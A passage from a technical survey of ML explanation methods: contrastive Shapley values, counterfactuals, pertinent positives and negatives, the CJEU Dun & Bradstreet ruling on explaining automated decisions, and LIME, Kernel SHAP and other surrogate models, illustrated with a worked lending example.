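Nguyen measured the effect by applying integrated gradients to the OLMoE model on 120 factual questions. The model's own earlier words received 29% of the total absolute score, and the question received 25%. Most of the rest went to tokens that mark the format of the conversation. When Nguyen held the earlier words fixed, the ranking of the prompt tokens also changed. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with the original, and on average only a little over half of the top five tokens stayed the same.

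The choice of quantity had a similar effect. Rankings based on the chosen token's logit and rankings based on its log probability had a correlation of only 0.57. Contrasting two tokens removes this choice, because the difference between their logits equals the difference between their log probabilities.

Choosing a contrast doesn't settle whether the output words already generated should receive scores. If the foil for "noir" is "blanc" (white), the words "Le chien est" would support both adjectives about equally, so their scores would mostly cancel and leave "black" in the prompt as the main evidence. If the foil is the feminine form "noire", "Le chien est" would be the main evidence because "Le chien" is masculine, and an analyst who scored only the prompt would miss it.

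OLMoE also shows that the scores from integrated gradients don't always add up to the correct total. The model sends each token to a few of its many specialised parts, called experts, and the selection can change abruptly along the path from the reference to the input. Gradients miss such jumps, as they do in decision trees. With 200 steps, the scores missed the correct total by a median of 47%. Holding the selection of experts fixed reduced the error to 17%. The ranking was still useful. Deleting tokens in order of score worked better than deleting them in random order for 91% of the words that Nguyen tested.

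Holding the earlier words fixed leaves out part of the prompt's influence, because the prompt also led the model to write those words. An analyst can capture more of that influence by explaining the whole answer, as Liang and colleagues do when they keep the response fixed and score only the prompt. A contrastive version would compare two complete phrases or reasoning steps instead of two tokens, which Tan and colleagues suggest as the next step for errors that no single token can repair.

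## Explaining a prediction against another input

The contrasts in the previous section compare two outputs for one input. An analyst can also compare two inputs and explain why the model treats them differently. This works even for a model with a single output, such as the lender's. It also covers a rejected applicant's likely questions about why somebody else did better and what would have led to approval.

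### Scores against one reference case

Take the applicant with a missed payment and a second loan, who scored 70, and compare this applicant with one other, r. Wherever a feature counts as unknown, the model receives r's value for it. The value function is then

v(S) = f(x_S, r_rest),

which involves no averaging, and the Shapley formula divides the difference f(x) − f(r) between the features. Luke Merrick and Ankur Taly study such comparisons in *The Explanation Game*, a 2019 paper that shares its title with the later one by Marques-Silva's group. For the lending model, the scores match those that integrated gradients gave earlier, and a comparison with an identical applicant gives 0 and 0:

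| Reference (x1, x2) | Share, case A | Share, case B | Score for x1 | Score for x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.25 | 0.4 | 30 | 40 |
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0 | 60 |
| (0, 1) | 0.25 | 0.1 | 50 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average, case A | | | 20 | 25 |
| Average, case B | | | 17 | 22 |

As before, the averages are the ordinary marginal Shapley values. Merrick and Taly prove that this holds for any model. The marginal value function is an average of single-reference value functions, one for each possible r. The Shapley formula only adds and subtracts values with fixed weights, so averaging before or after applying it gives the same result. The identity doesn't hold for conditional averages, because the group of applicants being averaged depends on which features are known.

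An ordinary SHAP score is therefore the mean of the scores from many comparisons. In case A, the missed payment scores 20 on average but doesn't score 20 in any of the four comparisons.

This also explains some scores that look wrong. Merrick and Taly imagine a moving company whose model recommends only men who are good lifters. Of the applicants, 90% are men and 50% are good lifters. For a man who lifts well, the marginal scores are 0.05 for sex and 0.45 for lifting, although the model requires both. The score for sex is low because most rejected applicants are men who lift poorly, and lifting accounts for the whole difference between them and him. An auditor who took the 0.05 as a measure of how much the model discriminates would badly underestimate the discrimination.

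Changing the reference can reverse a score's sign, as in the earlier income example, so positive and negative scores can cancel out when averaged. In that model, an applicant with the mean income gets an average score of 0 for income, as if income didn't matter. Merrick and Taly found something similar in a model of hourly bike rentals. For one prediction of 210 rentals, the hour of the day had a mean score of 3, while temperature had 47. Yet the hour had the largest absolute score in more than 60% of the comparisons with a single reference.

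They recommend looking at the spread of the scores before relying on the mean, and grouping the references that give similar scores. In one of their examples, a model gave a well-educated person a surprisingly low chance of earning more than $50,000 a year. Education had a mean score of −0.01, but it scored +0.08 in a group with 28% of the references and −0.47 in a group with 2%.

The spread also shows how far to trust a mean from a sample of references. With N random references, a 95% confidence interval is

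mean score ± 1.96 · (standard deviation of the single-reference scores) / √N.

In case A, the missed payment's scores of 30, 0, 50 and 0 have a standard deviation of about 21, so 100 references would give an average of 20, plus or minus 4. For the bike prediction, 100 references put the hour's score between −36 and 15, too wide a range to tell even whether it is positive or negative. Using the full test set narrowed the range to between 0 and 5.

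Merrick and Taly's main advice is to choose references that match the question. If a student asks why an essay got a B+, it is more useful to compare it with essays that got an A− than with every essay. Merrick and Taly tried this on a high-income borrower whom a loan model had given a risk of 0.28, too high for approval. When the borrower was compared with all applicants, credit score, income and debt ratio each had an attribution of 0.00. When the borrower was compared with accepted applicants only, their attributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest attribution in both comparisons, at 0.10 and 0.11, but only the second comparison shows that the other three features also raised the borrower's risk.

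### Searching for the nearest different outcome

To find a counterfactual, an analyst starts from a desired outcome instead of a given reference and searches for the nearest input that produces that outcome. Suppose the lender approves everyone who scores below 50. The lender then rejects only applicants with both features, and changing either feature alone reverses the decision.

Additive scores don't give this information. An applicant who reads that the missed payment contributed 20 of the 70 points might subtract the 20, get 50 and conclude that a clean payment record wouldn't have been enough.

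Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactuals as explanations for automated decisions in 2017. Rathi (2019), in *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP*, describes their search as minimising a loss with two parts, which one can write as

λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first part measures how far the prediction for the candidate x′ is from the desired output y′, and the second measures how far x′ is from the original input x. The weight λ sets how strictly the prediction must match y′. Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations*, instead minimise d(x, x′) over only those inputs that get the desired decision.

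The choice of distance d affects which features change. Suppose a risk score rises by 3 points per unit of feature a and by 4 points per unit of feature b, and it has to fall by 25 points. We could lower b alone by 6.25, or lower a by 3 and b by 4. The second option is closer to the original input if d is the sum of the squared changes (25 against 39), but the first is closer if d is the sum of their absolute values (6.25 against 7). Artelt and Hammer use the sum of absolute values because it tends to change few features, which makes the result easier to read.

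The nearest counterfactual also depends on the units. If the analyst records b in units a tenth as large, a counterfactual that changes only b must lower it by 62.5, so the nearest one lowers a by 8.3 instead. Analysts often correct for this by dividing each feature by its typical spread in the data, but the result then depends on who else is in the data.

Even with a fixed distance, there may be several counterfactuals. The rejected applicant has two at the same distance, and the search favours neither. Rathi's method deliberately returns many. It finds the features whose SHAP scores count against the desired class, replaces their values with those of similar cases in the data, and keeps every result that the model assigns to that class. For one iris flower, it proposed seven petal lengths between 3.0 and 4.0 cm in place of the real 1.4 cm. Its list also included the unchanged flower, which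 can't be a counterfactual. Across four kinds of model, it returned an average of 7 to 8 points for the flower data and 19 to 30 for the mobile phone data, which has more features, so the user still has to work out which alternatives matter.

Some alternatives are useless because nobody can act on them. The applicant can repay the second loan but can't undo a missed payment. Artelt and Hammer point out that a search with strict conditions can easily include more of them, such as "freezing" a feature at its real value. With the missed payment frozen, the only counterfactual left is the applicant without a second loan. Somebody has to choose these conditions, deciding for example that age is fixed and that income can rise but perhaps not double. A counterfactual changes only the model's inputs. If the applicant repaid the loan out of savings, and the model also used savings, the new score could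 differ from the counterfactual's score.

A counterfactual can also be unrealistic. In data with many features, such as images, tiny artificial changes to many features at once may reverse the decision without meaning anything to a person. Artelt and Hammer cite search methods that avoid this by requiring the counterfactual to be likely enough given the data.

### What must be present and what must be absent

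A counterfactual doesn't show which parts of the input were enough for the decision. In 2018 Amit Dhurandhar and colleagues introduced the contrastive explanation method, which finds both these parts and a counterfactual for a neural network's prediction. *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data* (Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to any classifier that returns probabilities.

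They give the example of a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever, who could have either flu or pneumonia. These symptoms are the "pertinent positives", which must be present for the diagnosis. The absence of chills and mucus points to flu rather than pneumonia, so chills and mucus are the "pertinent negatives", which must be absent.

For a table of data, "absent" needs a definition. The original method treated 0 as absent for every feature. Its successor lets the user choose a base value for each feature. If the user doesn't, it takes the median for numbers and the most common value for categories. The two parts of the explanation are then as follows:

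- The pertinent positive is the input with the fewest features away from their base values that still gets the same decision. No feature may be further from its base value than in the original.
- The pertinent negative is the closest input that gets a different decision. No feature may be nearer to its base value than in the original.

With base values of (0, 0), the lender's approved applicant whose only feature is a missed payment has one pertinent negative, the second loan, because adding it would get the applicant rejected. The pertinent positive is empty because an applicant with neither feature is also approved. Artelt and Hammer consider an empty pertinent positive uninformative and suggest reporting only the pertinent negative in such cases.

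Under this definition, the rejected applicant has no pertinent negative, because both features are already as far from their base values as they can be. This is odd, since removing either feature would lead to approval. Artelt and Hammer solve this problem by dropping the condition about base values and treating pertinent negatives simply as counterfactuals.

Dhurandhar and colleagues give a real example from German credit data, in which a decision tree rejected a loan application. The pertinent positive showed that the tree would still have rejected it if the applicant had needed no co-applicant and had owed less on credit cards. The pertinent negative showed that the tree would have approved it if the applicant had had more money in the checking account, a lower instalment rate and no dependants, although a bank could hardly advise an applicant to have no dependants.

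The method estimates gradients from queries, so it can find these inputs without access to the model's internals. It moves the input a short distance in many random directions, records how the probabilities change, and combines the results. The accuracy guarantee for this estimate assumes a smooth function, and decision trees are not smooth. For some simple models, Artelt and Hammer instead turn the search into a standard optimisation problem. With a linear classifier, a solver can find the best answer or show that none exists.

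The method computes a pertinent positive in two steps. The first step sets as many features as possible to their base values. It also tends to shrink the remaining features, so the second step moves those as close to their original values as possible without changing the model's decision.

Dhurandhar and colleagues also report that experts in finance, healthcare and other industries were moving away from surrogates such as LIME, which didn't meet their regulatory standards. These experts wanted explanations that follow the model closely but need only query access. A search over real model outputs provides such explanations.

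### Sets of features that settle a decision

Other research defines contrastive explanations by logic rather than distance. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) distinguishes explanations that answer "Why?" from those that answer "Why not?". Explanations of the "Why?" kind are sufficient sets, the sets of features that guarantee a decision, which his group also used to criticise Shapley scores. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) define a "Why not?" explanation as a set of features that can be changed to alter the decision while all other features stay the same. In both cases, the sets of interest are minimal, meaning that they contain no unnecessary features.

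| Applicant (x1, x2) | Decision | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal contrastive sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Approve | {x1}, {x2} | {x1, x2} |
| (1, 0) | Approve | {x2} | {x2} |
| (0, 1) | Approve | {x1} | {x1} |
| (1, 1) | Reject | {x1, x2} | {x1}, {x2} |

The lender rejects the last applicant because of both features together, so changing either one is enough for approval. The lender would reject the first applicant only if both features changed, because either clean record guarantees approval.

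Every sufficient set shares at least one feature with every contrastive set. If they shared none, changing only the features in the contrastive set could change the decision while the sufficient set stayed fixed, which contradicts the definition of a sufficient set. Conversely, a set that shares a feature with every contrastive set must be sufficient. Otherwise, some input would agree with the original on that set and still get a different decision, and the features in which the two inputs differ would form a contrastive set that shares no feature with it. Given all the minimal sets of one kind, an algorithm can therefore compute all the minimal sets of the other without querying the model again.

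A contrastive set contains the features to change but does not include their new values. Even if income would have to rise tenfold to lead to approval, {income} still counts as a contrastive set of one feature.

Individual features, such as pixels in an image, may also mean little to a person. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) apply the same definitions to concepts. They locate each concept as a direction in the model's internal representation and erase it to see whether the prediction changes. For some images that a model correctly classified as a ship, the concept "harbour" alone was sufficient for the prediction, which suggests that the model relied on the background.

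Checking that a set of concepts is sufficient for a prediction would normally require running the model with every combination of the other concepts erased. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming that if the model still makes its original prediction with some concepts erased, restoring any of them won't change that prediction. They then need only one run, with all the other concepts erased. If the prediction stays the same, the set is sufficient. They present evidence that the assumption is reasonable for their models.

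### How hard the search is

Ordyniak and colleagues find that most problems of this kind are NP-hard in general, even for some models that people regard as easy to interpret. No known method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem quickly, and the time may grow exponentially with the size of the model.

The smallest contrastive set is relatively easy to find for a decision tree. An algorithm can go through each leaf with a different decision and count the features that would have to change for the case to reach it. The leaf with the lowest count gives the smallest set.

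A decision set is a list of if-then rules in which a single matching rule is enough to, for example, reject an applicant. To reverse the rejection, a change to the input may have to stop several rules from matching without triggering another, even though a decision set looks at least as simple as a tree. Trying single features, then pairs, then triples works if only a few features need to change. But the number of combinations soon becomes very large, and Ordyniak and colleagues show that a method that avoids this growth is unlikely to exist.

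*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) finds a similar divide among additive models, which sum one-feature functions. If each feature has only a few possible values, an algorithm can quickly find the smallest change that flips the decision. It tries every value of each feature, calculates how far that feature could move the total, and changes the features that can move it furthest first until the decision flips. With many possible values, the problem is still quick to solve if the functions are splines (smooth curves made of simple pieces). It becomes NP-complete if they are neural networks or boosted trees, because finding the lowest point of even one such function can be hard.

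These results concern the worst case. Marques-Silva argues that modern logic solvers routinely handle very large instances of problems that are hard in theory. But Canizales and colleagues say that methods based on such solvers struggle with the most advanced vision models.

### A right to an explanation in European law

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it gave her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

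In case C-203/22, a court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice of the EU what explanation a company had to give a woman under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The resulting judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerns decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A person subject to such a decision can require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

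The judgment also mentions an explanation much like a counterfactual. The Vienna court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficient to tell the woman to what extent different data would have changed the result. This permits such explanations but doesn't require them, and it isn't part of the formal ruling at the end. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), is worded slightly more strongly (such information "could in particular be appropriate") but isn't binding.

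The lender in the example could therefore tell the rejected applicant that the score would have been 10 without the second loan and 20 without the missed payment. An ICE line for the applicant would arguably also fit the Court's wording, since it shows how the prediction varies with one piece of data. The additive scores of 20 and 25 fit it less well, because they don't show what the prediction would have been with different data.

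A company can't refuse to give an explanation just by citing trade secrets. If it believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that generally excluded access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR.

In March 2026, the EU Court of Justice ruled that a company may refuse a request for access to personal data if its sole purpose is to seek compensation, according to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of abusive request for access*.

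The GDPR itself may soon change. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October, in *Digital rulebook* (2026), that the member states had agreed on their position on a package of amendments. They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. In March, the campaign group EDRi had welcomed an early Council draft in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) because the draft appeared to drop proposed changes to the article on automated decisions. But the October position also aims to protect trade secrets, as Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), so the final text could still affect how much a company has to explain.

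## Surrogate models, and how far additive scores resemble them

The scores, curves and counterfactuals covered so far describe the outputs of the lender's model. The lender could instead give a rejected applicant a surrogate, which is a simpler model with nearly the same outputs. The applicant could then test any change without going back to the lender. Some researchers regard additive scores as surrogates.

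### Fitting one simple model to the whole black box

A global surrogate imitates the black box for all inputs. An analyst builds one as follows:

1. Collect a set of inputs. The real outcomes don't matter.
2. Run the black box on each input and record the output.
3. Fit a simple model to these outputs, such as a short decision tree, a list of if-then rules or a sum of one-feature curves.
4. Compare the two models on new inputs.

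For numerical outputs, a common measure of fidelity is

R² = 1 − Σ(f − g)² / Σ(f − f̄)²,

where g is the surrogate and f̄ is the black box's mean output. A perfect copy has an R² of 1. ICO's *Annexe 3*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, recommends R² for this purpose.

If the surrogate is a weighted sum of the two features, the best fit is −10 + 30·x1 + 40·x2 in case A and −4 + 30·x1 + 40·x2 in case B.

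| Applicant (x1, x2) | Black box | Surrogate, case A | Surrogate, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −10 | −4 |
| (1, 0) | 10 | 20 | 26 |
| (0, 1) | 20 | 30 | 36 |
| (1, 1) | 70 | 60 | 66 |
| R² | | 86% | 94% |

The slopes of 30 and 40 equal the rises in the partial dependence curves. The fit looks better in case B only because the common kinds of applicant count for more. The surrogate is 4 points off for the common kinds and 16 points off for the rare ones. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) measured how well additive models and small trees imitated black boxes for different groups of people, and found gaps in fidelity of up to 13.5% between groups. The gaps remained even when the black box was trained on equal numbers of people from each group.

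Fidelity also depends on which output we compare. If the lender rejects everyone who scores 50 or more, both surrogates reproduce every decision, although they get every score wrong.

A decision tree of depth two is exact in both cases. It can split on the second loan first and then on the missed payment, so a missed payment can add 10 points in one branch and 50 in the other. A tree with only one split, on the second loan, returns 5 or 45 in case A and has an R² of 55%.

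*Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) studies trees that have a linear formula in each leaf instead of a constant. For the lending model, such a tree needs only one split, on the second loan, with 10·x1 in one leaf and 20 + 50·x1 in the other. The splits handle the interactions, as in REPID's regional plots. One of the four algorithms the paper compares, SLIM, tries every possible split, which may favour some features for reasons unrelated to their effect. The other three first choose a feature with a statistical test, then look for the best place to split it.

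Each split in a tree leaves fewer rows for the next one, so large trees run short of data. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, get around this by making new data. They fit a probability distribution to the training inputs. To split a leaf, they draw new inputs from it that would reach that leaf, run the black box on them and choose the split that best separates the outputs. On all 12 test problems, their trees imitated the black box better than trees from the standard algorithm CART.

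The extra data also made the trees more stable. Two trees extracted from the same black box agreed on an average of 52% of their splits with 2,000 new inputs per split, and 67% with 20,000. An older method that also generates data reached 22% and 25%. But some of the new inputs may combine feature values that never occur together, so the tree may partly describe how the black box extrapolates.

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, fitted a sum of one-feature curves to a neural network's outputs. To check that the curves reveal what the network has learned, they trained a network on medical data with exact measurements, such as breathing rate, replaced by a few broad ranges. When they then fitted the curves using the exact measurements, the curves still showed steps at the edges of the ranges.

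### When a good imitation uses the wrong features

A surrogate that matches every output of the model may still compute those outputs differently. Suppose again that the lender's files contain x3, an exact copy of x1 that the model ignores. A surrogate tree that splits on x3 instead of x1 would have perfect fidelity for every applicant, but an auditor who read it would name the wrong record as the cause of a rejection.

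*A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) therefore distinguishes external fidelity (agreement between the two models' outputs) from internal fidelity. One way to check internal fidelity is to see whether both models rank the features in the same order. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) mentions comparing the models' SHAP scores. In this example, only marginal scores would show the difference.

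How much this matters depends on the surrogate's purpose. A surrogate that uses x3 predicts the real outcome just as well, which is enough if the goal is to replace the black box. Explaining the black box requires both kinds of fidelity.

### Curves over mixtures of features

A sum of one-feature curves cannot represent the lender's interaction, but an additive index model can. It has the form

g₁(β₁·x) + g₂(β₂·x) + … + g_K(β_K·x),

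where each β·x is a weighted sum of the features and each g is a smooth curve. For the lending model, one curve is enough. The mixture x1 + 2·x2 equals 0, 1, 2 or 3 for the four kinds of applicant, and a curve through 0, 10, 20 and 70 at those points reproduces every score. For features that can take any value, Vaughan and colleagues point out that a product is a difference of two squares. Here,

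40·x1·x2 = 10·(x1 + x2)² − 10·(x1 − x2)².

With enough curves, an additive index model can approximate any function as closely as needed. Vaughan and colleagues build theirs as a neural network in which one layer learns the mixtures, a separate small network learns each curve, and the last layer adds up the curves. A penalty during training removes unnecessary curves and keeps the mixtures short. They tested the network on an artificial formula that included the product of two features. It represented the product with two quadratic curves, and its mean squared error on new data was 0.0028, compared with 0.0025 from noise alone.

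But the mixtures can be hard to interpret. Nobody at the lender would recognise the quantity "one for a missed payment plus two for a second loan", and the same function can be written with different mixtures.

Maximum interpretation decomposition (MID) keeps the original features and adds interactions as separate surfaces. The *midr* software (Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa, 2025) fits a constant, one curve per feature and, optionally, one surface per pair of features, all together, minimizing squared error. Every surface must average zero at each value of either feature, so anything a curve could represent goes into the curves. The software reports the "uninterpreted variation ratio", which is 1 − R². In case A, this ratio is 14% with curves alone and 0 with the interaction.

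In one test, Asashiba and colleagues explained a neural network with 10 features, using 10 curves and 45 surfaces. The ratio was 0.12% on the training data and 0.53% on new data. Both are small, but the fourfold increase shows why the comparison in step 4 needs new inputs. Fitting all the pairs for 16 features and 10,000 rows took between 18 and 55 seconds with five of the six numerical methods they tried.

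MID uses only the black box's outputs for real cases, so two models that agree on every case that can occur get the same curves. If x1 and x2 are always equal, many pairs of curves fit equally well, and MID chooses the pair with the smallest total squared size. The models x1·x2, (x1² + x2²)/2 and x1² then all get the curve x²/2 for each feature, apart from a constant. ALE gives the same curves for the first two models, but for x1² it assigns no effect to x2.

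### LIME, a surrogate around one case

A local surrogate only has to imitate the black box near one input. The best-known method is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It works as follows:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can understand, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
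2. Make many copies of the input with random parts switched off, for example by deleting words or greying out patches.
3. Run the black box on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is a width that the analyst chooses.
5. Select at most K parts and fit a weighted sum of them to the outputs, so that copies with larger weights count for more.

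Each of the surrogate's inputs is 1 if a part is present and 0 if it is switched off. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one message, the important words included "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

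For the lending applicant with both features, let "switched off" mean 0 and let D² be the number of features switched off. The scores then depend on σ:

| Weight with one feature off | Weight with both off | Score for x1 | Score for x2 | Surrogate's output for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very wide) | 1 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| 1/3 | 1/9 | 40 | 50 | 67.5 |
| almost 0 (very narrow) | even closer to 0 | almost 50 | almost 60 | almost 70 |

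LIME gives the slopes of the global surrogate when the neighbourhood is very wide, and the effects of removing one feature at a time when it is very narrow. The ICO warns that it remains unclear how to define the neighbourhood properly, and that small changes to its scale can produce very different explanations.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. A weighted sum may fit the model badly even close to the case, though the analyst can measure the fit on the copies. The parts may also be unsuitable. For example, no selection of patches can explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

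A surrogate that can represent interactions fits better but is larger. *LIMEtree* (2020) uses a tree instead of a weighted sum, and the tree matches the model exactly on the copies if it can grow without limit. In the worst case, such a tree has one leaf for every combination of parts, so 20 parts could need over a million leaves.

### Shapley values from a regression

Lundberg and Lee noticed that LIME's surrogate has the same form as their explanation model g, a constant plus one score for each feature that is present, and asked which weights would turn LIME's scores into Shapley values. For M features, of which k are present, the answer is

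weight = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)],

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. This is the basis of Kernel SHAP. With four features, the weight is 1/4 for one or three present features and 1/8 for two. LIME gives the most weight to copies that are nearly complete, while Kernel SHAP treats nearly complete and nearly empty copies alike.

The weight is infinite when all or none of the features are present, so g must match the black box exactly in both cases. LIME does not require this, which is why its output for the applicant was 60 or 67.5 instead of 70. In practice, an analyst uses the two conditions to eliminate two unknowns and fits the others by ordinary weighted regression.

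With the applicant (0, 0) as the reference, g must return 0 with neither feature and 70 with both, so the two scores must sum to 70. The black box returns 10 with only the missed payment and 20 with only the second loan. These sum to 30, which is 40 short of 70, and least squares divides the 40 equally, so the scores are 30 and 40, as before. If the regression uses the marginal averages of case A, it gives 20 and 25.

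### Eight methods as local approximations

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) extends this view to eight methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients and integrated gradients. It shows that each finds the linear function that best approximates the black box over some neighbourhood of the case. The methods use different neighbourhoods and measure error differently. LIME and Kernel SHAP switch features on and off and compare outputs, while integrated gradients shrinks the whole input towards zero and compares slopes. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation don't fit the scheme, because their scores can differ between two networks that compute the same function.

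Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any simple model of the chosen type can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least d. For the lending model and linear surrogates, d is 10 points, so an analyst can only choose where an error of at least that size falls. The narrowest LIME surrogate, for example, is almost exact for three kinds of applicant but about 40 points off for the applicant with neither feature.

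The proof takes the input with the largest error and constructs a neighbourhood containing it. That neighbourhood may extend far from the case, so the theorem doesn't show that the explanation is bad close to the case. It is still a good reason to state which neighbourhood an explanation covers.

An experiment by Han and colleagues on a neural network that predicts life expectancy supports the practical point. They altered the features that each method had ranked as unimportant and measured how much the prediction changed. LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients did best when the researchers set those features to zero, and plain gradients did best when they added random noise.

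### Whether additive scores are surrogates

Whether additive scores come from a surrogate model in the strict mathematical sense depends on what counts as an input. *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (2021) describes all local post-hoc explainers, including SHAP, as surrogates. But the explanation model g takes only the presence or absence of features as inputs, and Han and colleagues write that approximating a function of continuous inputs with a function of yes/no inputs "is not true function approximation".

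The earlier model adds one point for every 1,000 of income. For an applicant who earns 30,000, with a reference of 0, Kernel SHAP gives income a score of 30. The explanation model can represent only those two incomes, and not, for example, 40,000. A linear surrogate would give the slope, one point per 1,000, which works for any income. Han and colleagues test whether a method recovers the black box's weights when the black box is itself linear. With continuous features, plain gradients do, while LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients return each weight multiplied by the feature's value.

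One could try to predict a new case by averaging the explanations of similar cases. Selbæk and Hammer show that this works for LIME when its local models take feature values as inputs, because one can run each model on the new case. It fails for SHAP because each case's scores sum to its prediction minus the mean prediction. Averaging those sums only averages the black box's predictions for similar cases, and invented scores with the same sums would give the same result. Analysts therefore turn SHAP scores into curves before using them to predict new cases.

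The use of regression also doesn't settle whether additive scores are a surrogate model. An ordinary average is the constant that fits a set of numbers with the least squared error, but few people would call it a surrogate. The applicant's scores in case A can be read either as parts of an approximation or as averages. The approximation is wrong when only the missed payment is known, because the explanation model gives 25 + 20 = 45 and the correct marginal average is 40. But the scores of 20 and 25 are exactly right as averages over the two orders of revealing the features.

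Partial dependence curves and counterfactuals are less like surrogates than additive scores are, because both report real outputs of the black box. A curve is wrong only to the extent that the sampled rows are unrepresentative, and anyone with access to the black box can check a counterfactual with one query.

Analysts can also compute additive scores from a surrogate, and these do depend on its fidelity. The midr software gives each feature its curve's value plus half the value of each two-feature surface that includes it. With the interaction included, the applicant's scores in case B are 15 + 4/2 = 17 and 20 + 4/2 = 22, which happen to equal the marginal Shapley values. With curves alone in case A, the scores are 15 and 20. They sum to 35 instead of 45 because the surrogate returns 60 for an applicant whose real score is 70.

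### What depends on the answer

The label matters because it determines what a reader can do with an explanation and which errors to ask about.

| Explanation | What it gives for a new applicant | Main sources of error |
|---|---|---|
| Global surrogate | A prediction | Low fidelity, overall or for one group |
| LIME with feature values as inputs | A prediction, reliable only near the original case | Poor local fit, badly chosen width |
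| SHAP scores from the black box | Nothing without a further step | Too few samples |
| Partial dependence curve | The average prediction at that feature value | Too few or unrepresentative rows |
| Counterfactual | Nothing, unless the applicant matches it | None, if the analyst reran the black box |

Mittelstadt and colleagues object that people don't know where an approximation fails. This objection applies fully to the first two rows. A fidelity figure would not show how much scores from the black box depend on the value function or the reference.

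Regulators' guidance doesn't consistently distinguish surrogate models from other explanation methods. The ICO lists surrogate models separately from SHAP, partial dependence plots and counterfactuals, but groups them all under "supplementary models" and refers to the model that SHAP "is approximating". A company that follows such guidance should report a surrogate's R² on new data and, for SHAP scores, the choices made in calculating them.

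## Comparing explanations by rebuilding the model's predictions

Partial dependence plots and SHAP scores don't return a prediction for every input, as a surrogate does, so an analyst can't directly measure how closely they match the black box. This makes it hard to say which of them describes a model better. Selbæk and Hammer use a fixed procedure to turn each explanation into a predictor, then compare its outputs with the black box's on new cases. Yin and Neubig instead had students guess a model's outputs from its explanations. Calculating the predictions is cheaper and more consistent than asking students, but it doesn't show whether anybody understands the explanation.

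### From explanation to predictor

Partial dependence and ALE already produce curves, so the recipe is short:

1. Compute one curve per feature from the training data.
2. Shift each curve so that it averages zero over those data.
3. For a new case, read each curve at the case's own feature value.
4. Add the readings to the black box's mean prediction.

In case A of the lending example, the mean is 25 and the shifted curves are −15 and +15 for the missed payment and −20 and +20 for the second loan. The predictor therefore returns −10, 20, 30 and 60 for the four kinds of applicant, whose real scores are 0, 10, 20 and 70. The predictor's R² is 0.86, which is the model's additive share.

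The method fits only the overall level. Selbæk and Hammer could have fed the curves into a trainable model, but such a model might learn interactions by itself or compensate for a bad curve, so the result would partly measure that model's ability.

SHAP scores need an extra step because each applies to a single case. For every feature, Selbæk and Hammer sort the training cases into 20 bins by feature value, average the scores in each bin and join the averages with straight lines. A yes/no feature needs only two averages. In case A, a missed payment scores 10 for applicants without a second loan and 20 for those with one, for an average of 15. The scores for applicants without a missed payment average −15, so the SHAP curve is the same as the partial dependence curve. For LIME, they multiply each local slope by the distance between the case's feature value and the mean, then bin and average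 the results in the same way.

The simpler method of averaging the summed SHAP scores of similar cases ignores how each sum is divided among the features, as the previous section showed. It also reproduces the model's predictions perfectly for training cases but less well for new ones, a gap that is easy to mistake for a fault in SHAP.

### The best additive summary, if features are independent

Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, no other sum of one-feature functions comes closer to the model, in mean squared error, than the summed partial dependence curves. Let g be the sum of those curves and the mean, let h = f − g be what they leave out, and let a be any competing sum of one-feature functions. Then

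E[(f − a)²] = E[(g − a)²] + 2·E[(g − a)·h] + E[h²].

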